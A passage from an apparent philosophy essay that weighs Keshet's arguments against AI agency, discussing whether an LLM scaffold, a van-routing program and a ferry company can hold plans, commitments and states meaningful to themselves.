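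He is right about randomness, but the scaffold's defender doesn't need to rely on it. A programmer could make the model always pick the most probable continuation, and its plan for June would still guide its work. We also can't tell what a model has learned from its training goal alone. Plunkett and colleagues found that models could describe weights they had acquired in training, which is hard to reconcile with Keshet's claim that a model's outputs involve no self-reference.

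Keshet's stronger point is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Such an agent would have no clear standpoint on promises. But this is a failure of coherence over time, and a scaffold that kept notes of its commitments and corrected itself might avoid it.

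He also replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But the planning theory also has requirements for how plans and policies affect one another inside the agent, so his reply doesn't show that the theory's conditions are too weak.

If meaning must not come from outside, the van program clearly doesn't qualify. The 5 in its table stands for a late parcel only because its programmers use it that way. The ferry company has a better case, since the people who give its safety rule a meaning include its own directors and managers. Keshet excludes the scaffold's language model, but whether it should be excluded depends on what he means by a state being meaningful *for* a system. Ruth also learned what "debt" means from other people, so the word's origin can't settle the question.

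Perhaps a state is meaningful for a system if the system uses it to keep track of something, notices when it is wrong and corrects it. The scaffold may meet that condition when it discovers that it misread a date and fixes the ledger. Or perhaps a state is meaningful for a system only if the system is a subject to whom things appear a certain way. Keshet doesn't list consciousness among his requirements, and he stays neutral about what intrinsic intentionality consists in. But if he means that a subject is required, his argument depends on consciousness after all, and he needs to show that only a conscious subject can have a standpoint.
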